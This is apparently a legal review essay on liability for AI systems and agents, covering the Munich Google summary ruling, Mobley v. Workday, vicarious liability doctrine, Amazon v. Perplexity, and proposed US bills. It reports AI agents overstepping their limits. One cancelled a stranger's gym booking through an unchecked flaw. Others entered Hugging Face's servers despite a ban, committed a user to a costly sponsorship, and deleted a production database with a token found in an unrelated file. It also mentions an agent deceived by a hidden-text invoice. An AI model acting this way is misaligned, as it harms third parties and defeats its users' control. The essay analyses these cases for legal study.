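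In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, Munich's regional court held Google liable as a direct interferer for an AI summary. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with its sources. Earlier courts had excused search engines from checking everything because people could not use the internet without them, but people can manage without AI summaries. Users could have checked the links, but that didn't excuse Google, just as the chance to read the article inside doesn't excuse a false headline in German courts.

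The court also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims.

This liability required no fault because the publishers sought only an order to stop, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. To get damages, they would have had to prove intent or negligence. Knowledge still had some relevance, because the judges suggested that Google's duty to check a summary might arise only after a complaint. They did not have to decide this, since the publishers had complained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reads the ruling as making liability depend on control. That fits most of the reasoning, but a company that had received no complaint could still argue that its case was different.

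The order is an interim injunction, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may consider the principle in another case first. According to Vetrugno, an appeals court in Hamm imposed a similar duty under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court.

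### Workday as the employer's legal agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software to receive and screen applications, and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

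Workday replied that discrimination law covers employers and that it was a software vendor. But the federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company uses people or software to do it. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because it had no part in deciding whom to hire.

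The legal agent in this theory is Workday the company, not its software. Ordinarily a principal is liable for what its legal agent does, but this theory makes Workday liable for its own actions.

Mobley's claims required different states of mind, and this largely determined which of them survived:

| Claim | State of mind required | Result in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination | Intent. Awareness that a tool harms a group is not enough. | Dismissed |
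| Aiding and abetting employers' discrimination | Knowledge that the employers were discriminating | Dismissed, with permission to try again |
| Disparate impact: a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group | None | Allowed to proceed |

At the hearing, Judge Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law didn't cover vendors, no one would be liable, because the employer wouldn't know what the vendor had done. Treating the vendor as the employer's agent brings it under the statute, so it can be held liable.

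The theory fits awkwardly with the usual idea of agency, in which the agent works under the principal's control. Judge Lin observed that Mobley had not alleged tight control by Workday's customers, and she counted this as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the customers still have enough control, because they can switch features off, override a result or end the contract. But almost any supplier's customers can do those things. Workday differs from the maker of a spreadsheet because its customers delegate a hiring decision to it. Chang would apply the theory even to a tool that only recommends candidates, if recruiters almost always follow its recommendations.

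No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she held that under California law Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The following month she refused to allow an early appeal on the age claim, as Mealey's reports in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, so Workday could eventually defeat the age claim even if it was an agent.

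On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could assess agency only job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the group, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence whether or not employers had turned on a disputed feature (112 had, nearly 500 had not). This last comparison shows little without the rates, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

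Workday has also kept its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. A magistrate judge ruled in May that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). If the claim depended on what Workday knew, the ruling could have badly damaged the plaintiffs' case. Because they allege disparate impact, they can try to prove their claim from hiring outcomes instead, though Workday says the data they obtained does not include applicants' ages.

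### How vicarious liability works

Air Canada was liable for its own carelessness and Google for its own statement, and Workday may be liable for its own part in hiring. Vicarious liability instead makes a party that did nothing wrong pay for someone else's wrong. Its main form is **respondeat superior** (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of employment, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Unlike vicarious liability for copyright infringement, which was at issue in *Cox*, it doesn't require a direct financial interest in the wrong. Courts justify it on the grounds that the employer benefits from the work, is well placed to reduce the risks, and can usually afford to pay damages or buy insurance.

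The **scope of employment** covers work the employer has assigned and other conduct under its control. It excludes independent conduct that the employee does not intend to serve the employer in any way. Disobeying the employer does not by itself put an employee outside the scope. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to race or obstruct rival buses. One of them pulled across a competitor's path and caused a crash, and the company was liable because he was doing his job, though badly. A driver who takes the bus to visit a friend is outside the scope of employment, on what an English judge had earlier called "a frolic of his own".

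An AI agent that breaks a rule to finish its task resembles the disobedient driver. If the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had been employees, OpenAI's ban on internet access would probably not have put their conduct outside the scope of employment. The forged invoice in the deposit case would probably not have put that agent's conduct outside the scope either, because a clerk deceived by a forger is still doing the clerk's job.

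Under the **control test**, a worker is an employee if the employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done, even if it never uses that right. The label in the contract is not decisive. **Independent contractors** decide for themselves how to do a job, and their clients are usually not liable for their wrongs. If a shop uses an outside delivery firm whose driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist normally has to sue the firm, but if the driver is on the shop's own staff, the cyclist can sue the shop. Clients can still be liable in some cases, including when they choose a contractor carelessly or hire one for some kinds of especially dangerous work.

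An AI agent resembles both an employee and a contractor. It works out most of the steps itself, as a contractor does, but the business that deploys it can rewrite its instructions, remove its tools and record everything it does, which is more control than any employer has over a person. Treating it as a contractor also raises a practical problem. The cyclist can sue the delivery firm, which has a bank account and probably insurance, but an AI agent has neither.

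**Apparent authority** protects outsiders when a company's own conduct leads them to reasonably believe that someone acts for it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on an engineering society's committee arranged for an official letter implying that a competitor's boiler safety device did not meet the society's code. The US Supreme Court held that the society was liable under antitrust law, even if it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, because its reputation had made the letter persuasive.

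Moffatt had a similar reason to trust the chatbot, since Air Canada had put it on its website to answer customers. Apparent authority would therefore have fit his case fairly well, although the tribunal did not rely on it. Most American states have a statute under which software can form a contract for the company that uses it, even if no person reviewed the terms. But that statute covers agreements and does not make the company liable for harm to strangers.

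### The missing wrong

Respondeat superior requires a wrong by the employee. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist despite driving with perfect care, the driver has done nothing wrong, so the employer isn't vicariously liable. An AI agent owes no duties, so on a strict view it can never commit a wrong, and its "employer" can never be vicariously liable. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy doesn't solve this, because it creates no duty for the AI to breach.

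A New York case narrows the gap a little by showing that an employer can be liable even when the victim has no claim against the employee. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), an employee driving for work carelessly injured his wife. The law at the time did not let a wife sue her husband over such an injury, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that she could sue his employer because the driving was still wrongful. However, the husband owed his wife a duty of care, which an AI agent does not owe to anyone.

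In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI agents by objective standards such as reasonable care. A court would look at what the agent did, not what it intended. The people and companies using the agent would be responsible if its conduct fell below the standard.

This works fairly well for negligence. No reasonable bookkeeper would empty a tenants' deposit account because of one line in an invoice, so the accounting firm would be liable. The comparison is harder where people and machines differ. A human bookkeeper would never have seen white text on a white background. Suppose also that an AI agent makes one bad payment in 100,000, and human bookkeepers make ten. Courts find drivers negligent for a single lapse despite years of safe driving. The same approach would make the firm liable for that one payment, even though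 using the AI agent was the safer choice.

That result depends on whose conduct the court judges. Ayres and Balkin say that holding AI agents to objective standards means holding the people and organisations behind them to standards of care. If a court therefore asked only whether the accounting firm had chosen and supervised the system carefully, the claim would be ordinary negligence, and the firm might win. The proposal supplies the wrongful act the claim otherwise lacks only if the court judges the AI agent's own act and holds the firm responsible for it.

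An objective standard of care also doesn't help where the law requires intent, as the hacking statute does. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would attribute intent to an AI agent based on what its actions were for. Under this approach, the AI agents that entered Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private code would count as having intended to get in, regardless of what, if anything, went on inside the agents.

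That would supply the element missing from a case against OpenAI, but perhaps too easily. A court that won't assemble a guilty mind from several employees' innocent knowledge, as in *SAIC*, is unlikely to find one in software when no employee intended the access. *Mobley* illustrates a second problem. A screening tool that consistently rejects Black applicants could be said to function to exclude them, so a disparate impact claim would start to turn into one for intentional discrimination. Federal law allows punitive damages for intentional race discrimination but not for disparate impact. A system's function seems more useful as evidence of a developer's or deployer's intent than as a substitute for that intent.

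*Law-Following AI* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, offers a third answer. It proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and designing them to refuse illegal orders. This would not require giving them rights. If an AI agent broke the law, its breach would provide the wrong required to hold its principal liable under respondeat superior.

Of the three approaches, this one fits the doctrine best and would change the law most. It would probably require legislation, and in states such as Utah a court might have to decide whether something with duties but no rights counts as a legal person. American maritime law has a partial precedent. A claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can hold the ship liable for the fault of a pilot whom the law required its owner to take on board. But a court can sell a ship to pay the claimant, whereas an AI agent has no assets, so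 the company behind it would pay every judgment. A legislature that wanted this result could make the company liable without treating the agent as a wrongdoer.

Judging the act by an objective standard is therefore the most practical approach to negligence, and courts could adopt it without new legislation. For wrongs that require intent, none of the three approaches is a good substitute for finding a person who had that intent.

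### Whether agency law suits software

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or exceeds its authority. He is more doubtful about the usual solutions, in which employers reward good work, monitor staff and punish misconduct. These may fail with AI agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

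In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) object to applying agency law directly to AI agents, because the agents are software. They would use the law to specify which harms to avoid and leave much of the prevention to engineering. One of their tools is the API, the interface through which one program requests a service from another. In the deposit case, the bank's API could refuse any large payment to a new payee until a person confirmed it, whether the AI agent was loyal, careless or deceived.

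These are good reasons not to manage an AI agent like a member of staff, but they are weaker reasons not to make its employer pay. The prospect of paying $60,000 gives the accounting firm a reason to restrict the AI agent, which is what the tenants need, whether or not the agent fears dismissal. Kolt's doubts still matter, because if the firm can't supervise the system, vicarious liability will sometimes make the firm pay for accidents it could have prevented only by not using the AI agent at all.

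### Developer or deployer

Courts would also have to decide who the employer is. The closest precedents concern borrowed workers. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), Standard Oil supplied a winch and its operator to a contractor loading a ship. The operator carelessly lowered a load and injured one of the contractor's men. The contractor's staff signalled when to raise and lower loads, but the Supreme Court held that the operator was still Standard Oil's employee. It reasoned that the signals were information about what the job required, and that Standard Oil kept control over how he did it.

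A developer that runs an AI agent on its own servers looks a lot like Standard Oil, and a deployer that merely sends it tasks looks like the contractor. But many deployers do much more than send signals:

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Seldom chooses particular tasks | Chooses the job, or lets its users choose |
| Controlling how the work happens | Trains the model and sets general limits | Chooses tools, permissions and points where a person must approve |
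| Stopping the AI agent | Can do so if it hosts the model | Can usually withdraw access |
| Dealing with outsiders | Often invisible to them | Usually presents the AI agent as part of its own service |
| Benefiting from the task | Receives a fee | Gets the work done, or sells it to a customer |

The deployer is usually the better party to hold liable for an AI agent's actions. It decides what the agent is for, and the injured person can normally identify it. Schneier also argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. In the deposit case, this points to the accounting firm, which turned off human approval. The developer would still be liable under negligence or product liability for its own failures, such as not warning anyone about its test results.

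The answer should change if the developer keeps the important decisions for itself. If the accounting firm had bought a finished payment service whose approval settings it could not see or alter, the developer would have the control that Standard Oil had. But Chang points out that a company that only publishes a model for others to run has no agency relationship with the businesses that use it, so of the two, only the deployer could be the employer. Contracts can move the cost afterwards. Workday negotiates indemnities with its customers, under which one side agrees to cover the other's losses. But the tenants never signed such a contract, so it could not stop them from suing whichever company the court treated as the employer.

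## Gym booking and Amazon v. Perplexity: users whose agents enter other people's systems

Whichever company counts as an AI agent's employer, the user set it to work. The user is therefore an obvious defendant when the agent gets into someone else's computer system, even if the user never imagined that it would. In August 2026 an Australian broadcaster reported that a man had asked his AI agent for a place in a gym class and it had removed a stranger from the waiting list. The same month, an American appeals court concluded that when people shop on Amazon through an AI agent, the shoppers, not the agent's developer, access Amazon's computers.

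### The gym waiting list

The broadcaster ABC identified the man only as Andrew. He works for a company that sells AI products and found booking gym classes a chore, so he gave the job to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which he had connected to Anthropic's Claude model. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent first found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which moved Andrew up to third.

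Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't, because the system did check identity when somebody made a booking or joined a list. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back. Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the company that made the booking software, but nobody seems to have told the stranger.

Accounts differ on whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked to move up. The Next Web, citing ABC, says it came before, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), also linked the cancellation to his request, describing it as an unintended way of achieving what he had asked for, and one he had not explicitly approved. The story rests largely on Andrew and his messages, because the software company told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters.

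| Step | Who acted | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the booking system into use | Software company | Unknown. It had protected bookings and waiting lists, but not cancellations. | Check who was cancelling |
| Asks the AI agent to book classes | Andrew | He wanted places in popular classes. Nothing suggests that he knew of any flaw. | Tell the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary member |
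| Reads that the agent can book beyond the gym's limit | Andrew | The agent had found a way around one of the gym's rules | Stop it, or forbid any more workarounds |
| Asks whether it can move him to the top | Andrew | Other people were ahead of him. He did not know how the agent might move him. | Ask how before letting it try |
| Cancels the stranger's place (before or after the request) | No person; the AI agent did it | Andrew learned of it only afterwards | Require approval for anything that affects other people |

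Andrew knew the goal but not the means. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted by The Next Web, thinks this excuses Andrew too easily, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. But a member could ask a receptionist for the same thing without doing anything improper, since the receptionist can refuse.

The agent's first message is stronger evidence against him. Once he had read it, he had reason to suspect that the agent would look for another flaw. That might support a negligence claim, especially since he could have guarded against this with one more sentence in his instructions. But having reason to suspect is far less than the intent that the American hacking statute requires. If the cancellation came before his request, the case against him is weaker, because the request can't have caused the cancellation. A claimant would then have to blame him for how he set the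 agent up, or for not stopping it in the few minutes after its first message.

Andrew was also in effect his own deployer. He had picked the software and the model and given the agent its access, so he controlled things that the property manager in the deposit case left to the accounting firm. That makes "I only set the goal" a weaker defence for him than for the customer of a finished product. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, told ABC that any of the person who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and even the operator of the vulnerable system could be liable, and that Australian law on this was unsettled.

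### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts sort such cases by how the person and the AI system divided the planning. One of the three categories, collaborative planning, has two forms:

| Kind of interaction | Test | Example | Who would usually be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step and decides what to do with the output | A calculator or a search query | Whoever is liable under the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
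| Collaborative planning, with the AI choosing the means | The person sets the goal and the AI agent works out how to reach it | Arranging a speaking slot at a conference | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| Collaborative planning, with the person following the AI | The AI recommends and the person carries it out | Lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty; the professional if it gave fair warning |
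| Autonomous drift | The AI system substitutes a new aim that it never put to the user | A companion chatbot that moves towards encouraging self-harm | The developer, under strict product liability |

The conference example is real. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

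Yao would have a court classify the harmful step, and not the whole incident, by putting four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, without asking for confirmation?

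In Heyneman's case, sponsoring the event was one way of getting into it, so the sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, which makes it collaborative planning. Yao argues that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and that the developer or deployer may be liable for omitting a spending cap or a request for approval. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make contracts, he might bear part of the blame.

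The gym case is harder to classify because the timing is disputed. If Andrew asked first, the agent removed the person at the front as a crude way of moving Andrew up, so the case resembles Heyneman's. If the agent had already cancelled the booking while testing what it could do, the cancellation is much more weakly linked to Andrew's goal, and a court might call it drift.

Yao bases the category of drift on the rule that an employer isn't liable for an employee's "frolic". This creates an odd incentive, because users become safer from liability the further their AI agents stray from their tasks. Someone who gives an agent broad permissions could be better off than someone whose agent stays close to its instructions. Yao also allows for the user's own negligence, but this reduces the problem only if courts apply it to drift as well as to collaborative planning.

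### The dangerous animal

A harsher approach treats the user of an AI agent like the owner of an animal. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, describes the American rules but rejects them as a model. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does. The owner of a domestic animal such as a dog is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was dangerous. This is usually proved by an earlier attack, so lawyers talk of "one free bite".

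Under the rule for domestic animals, the agent's message about booking too far ahead might count as notice to Andrew that it had a harmful tendency. He could reply that knowing about a minor fault did not mean he knew the agent was prone to cause more serious harm.

It is also unclear whose bites should count. One dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs, but thousands of people may be running the same version of the same model, so an accident with one copy is evidence about the rest. The Next Web mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test runs. If published results like these count as a first bite for everybody, no user gets a free bite, and the rule becomes much like the one for tigers. Developers will also normally hear about accidents long before most users do, so the requirement of known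 danger fits developers better.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reaches a similar result for criminal law without comparing AI agents to animals. He would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge and reserve offences of intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

Pearson wants nearly the opposite, a "negligence shield" under which users answer only for intentional or reckless misuse. He imagines a grandparent whose blog repeats a scandalous falsehood that an AI system made up. He argues that few users understand the technology, and that a shield would encourage them to use it while giving companies a reason to catch careless uses themselves. He relies on *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a judge declined to punish a lawyer for citing cases that Google's chatbot had invented, although the lawyer was "perhaps even grossly negligent".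 But that court was deciding whether to impose sanctions, which required bad faith, not who should compensate an injured stranger.

A shield would work badly for the stranger at the gym, who would have to pursue the makers of the model or of free software that Andrew had set up himself. Strict liability would be too harsh on users. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it even on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. It would be harder to justify for customers, who know less than the makers. Ordinary negligence seems the best rule for users, because it lets courts expect more of someone who works in the AI industry and has just read a warning than of Pearson's grandparent.

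### Amazon and the Comet browser

There is no sign that Andrew's gym had told anyone to keep AI agents out, but Amazon had told Perplexity to do so. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent called the Assistant, which can use a customer's Amazon account to find and buy products. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA, the federal hacking statute, and California's equivalent, complaining among other things that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. Perplexity clearly knew that Amazon objected. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts but Amazon had not, and the dispute was about whose permission counted.

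Amazon had a good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and Facebook users had given it their passwords. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still revoke Power's access, and that Power's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw the visitor out despite the friend's permission.

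In March 2026 the district court accepted Amazon's argument and granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the case was decided. At the appeal hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing the key to Perplexity, which then went in. But on 4 August he and the other two judges lifted the injunction.

The judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is only a tool. They then had to decide which person was using it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the steps that mattered:

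1. the user gives the Assistant a task;
2. the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers;
3. those servers send back instructions for navigating the site; and
4. the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. McCarthy (2026) adds in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution.

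The route that data takes seems a weak basis for choosing a defendant. Perplexity's servers determined and sent the instructions that matter to Amazon, namely where to click and what to buy. A developer can also choose the route. If it sends the traffic through the customer's computer, it benefits from this ruling, but if it runs the same AI agent on its own servers, it may look like Power. Cooley notes that greater control by the developer could also change the result. The court ruled only on "access" under the hacking statutes and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

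On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the district court, where Amazon has amended its complaint to say that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence about Perplexity's own servers (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Because the August ruling dealt only with Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far, new facts about how the Assistant works could still change the outcome.

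### Who learns what from a complaint

If Perplexity had run the Assistant entirely on its own servers, *Power Ventures* would probably apply, and Perplexity could rely on its customers' permission only until it received Amazon's objection. On the facts the Ninth Circuit accepted, however, even explicit notice did not make Perplexity liable under the CFAA, because knowing that access is unwelcome doesn't matter if someone else is accessing the system.

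Notice could still matter to the claims the court left open. In California, a company can be liable for inducing a breach of contract if it knew of the contract and knew its actions were substantially certain to cause a breach. A letter saying that Amazon's terms forbid what the Assistant does would be strong evidence of both. The letter would help Amazon less with a claim that the Assistant had interfered with its computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee kept emailing thousands of Intel's staff after the company told him to stop. The California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor disrupted how they worked.

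When Amazon sends Perplexity a letter, customers shopping through Comet learn nothing from it. Their obligations come mainly from Amazon's terms of service, which can bind people who clicked "accept" without reading them. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that Amazon can still use those terms to regulate access.

The ruling may have made the shopper's position worse. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users, since they are the ones accessing its computers. Amazon would still have to prove that a shopper lacked authorisation and meant to access its computers without it, so closing the shopper's account would be much easier.

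A complaint about the gym bookings would have had the same uneven effect. If the software company had written to Anthropic about the cancellations, Anthropic would have had specific knowledge of the problem and perhaps a way to reduce it for everyone. The complaint would not have reached Andrew, who was put on notice by a message from his own AI agent.

### Approval clicks and the moral crumple zone

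A request for approval can also give users knowledge, or at least the appearance of it. ASD advises people to review, approve and monitor what their AI agents do, particularly when other users may be affected. Yao would require an AI agent to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it.

The wording of a permission prompt matters a great deal. If Andrew had clicked "yes" to "Cancel another member's place so that you move up one?", he would have known the means as well as the goal and would have had very little defence. A "yes" to "Allow access to the booking system?" would prove only that he let the agent into the system, which he needed to do to book a class. Andrew did give one well-informed approval that evening, replying "Yeah, send it" when the agent showed him its draft of the email reporting the flaw. As far as the published messages show, it had not asked him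 before cancelling a stranger's booking.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little real control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a person blamed for an automated system can end up protecting its maker.

An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen even when the human operator was at fault. The car was driving itself, and police said the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving and relied on her to step in. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

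An approval button can put a user in a similar position. If an AI agent asks fifty times a day for permission to open files and visit websites, most people will stop reading the requests, and the one that matters may look like the other forty-nine. The developer designed the requests and can probably measure how quickly users click through them. After an accident, the developer can also produce a record showing that the user agreed.

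Yao points out that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex may ask permission before technically risky steps, such as running commands or using the network. It is less clear that they ask before steps with serious legal consequences, such as making a large financial commitment or harming a third party. A single permission granted at setup is even less of a safeguard when the agent then runs for weeks.

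Courts should give users' approvals some weight, because some users fully understand what they are allowing. Yao would let an informed and specific waiver increase the user's share of the fault, but would not treat "send replies autonomously" as permission to publish invented accusations about someone. That seems right, because a click is good evidence only that the user knew what was in the request, and only if they had a realistic chance to read it.

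An approval step can also prevent harm by making the AI agent wait. Heyneman was asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship. If the agent had needed his approval, it would not have agreed until he woke up and saw the price.

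## Two bills in Congress: liability with and without proof of knowledge

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has so far been of little use against the companies behind AI agents. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Amazon's shoppers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the access to Hugging Face. In autumn 2026, members of Congress proposed two bills to address this. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if the developers lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agents could hack. The bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make developers liable for harm even if they had been careful.

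Neither proposal had become law by early December, and any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley promoted the senators' bill at a hearing he chaired on 30 September. He said AI agents are a product, and people who make a product "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced it. On 1 October, Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that they had, but a day later LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* described only plans to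 do so.

A Chinese-language news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives more detail. In translation, the bill would amend the CFAA with separate rules for two kinds of defendant:

- An **operator** is liable if it knows that its AI agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A **developer** is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its AI agent was able to hack.

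Both would face criminal and civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases as well as the Justice Department.

The operator rule is hard to interpret because it combines two mental states. It could require the operator to know that the AI agent is going to hack somebody, which will rarely be true unless the operator wants the hack to happen. Or it could require the operator to knowingly run the agent despite a serious risk of hacking, which is closer to Hawley's "reckless deployment". A business that has read about three intrusions by the AI agent it uses, and keeps using it without new precautions, would probably be liable on the second reading but not on the first.

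The two accounts of the developer rule also differ. In Hawley's, someone at the company must have known of the risk, whereas the "should have known" standard in 葉's could make a developer liable for a hacking ability it never tested for. If 葉's account is accurate, the bill is considerably tougher on developers than Hawley's summary suggests.

That would suit a claim for damages better than a criminal charge. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and American law seldom imprisons people for what they should have known. One exception is the Clean Water Act, which allows up to a year in prison for negligent pollution. But in *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a case about threats on Facebook, the Supreme Court refused to read a criminal statute as covering someone who had merely failed to realise how his words would sound. Congress can still choose negligence as the standard if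 it does so in clear words. As with Florida's proposal, recklessness would be a more defensible standard for the crime, with constructive knowledge left to the civil claim.

The bill may also need to change the CFAA's exclusion of civil claims for negligent software design, because a developer would argue that the exclusion covers a failure to build in safeguards.

Even with that problem fixed, the bill would cover only hacking. In the deposit case, the property manager had given the AI agent access to the tenants' account, so paying the forger was not hacking, and the tenants would have to rely on another law.

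### The CLAIM Act

Trahan released a draft of her proposal, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under its central rule, developers would be responsible for harm "even if they took reasonable care", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

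This is strict liability. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) compares it to the rule for the owner of a tiger. The injured person still has to prove that the tiger caused the injury and how much the injury cost.

The focus on third parties could exclude some victims. In April a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login credentials. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's production database. Because PocketOS was using the agent itself, it might not count as a third party and might have to rely on its contracts with its suppliers. The car rental businesses that depended on the database would have a better claim.

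Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, favours a narrower kind of strict liability. LaCasse reports that Ohm would apply it to deployers as well as developers, but only for serious physical injury or death connected to a cyberattack. For other losses, Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA. A company whose only loss is the cost of repairs would therefore gain more from Trahan's draft than from Ohm's strict liability.

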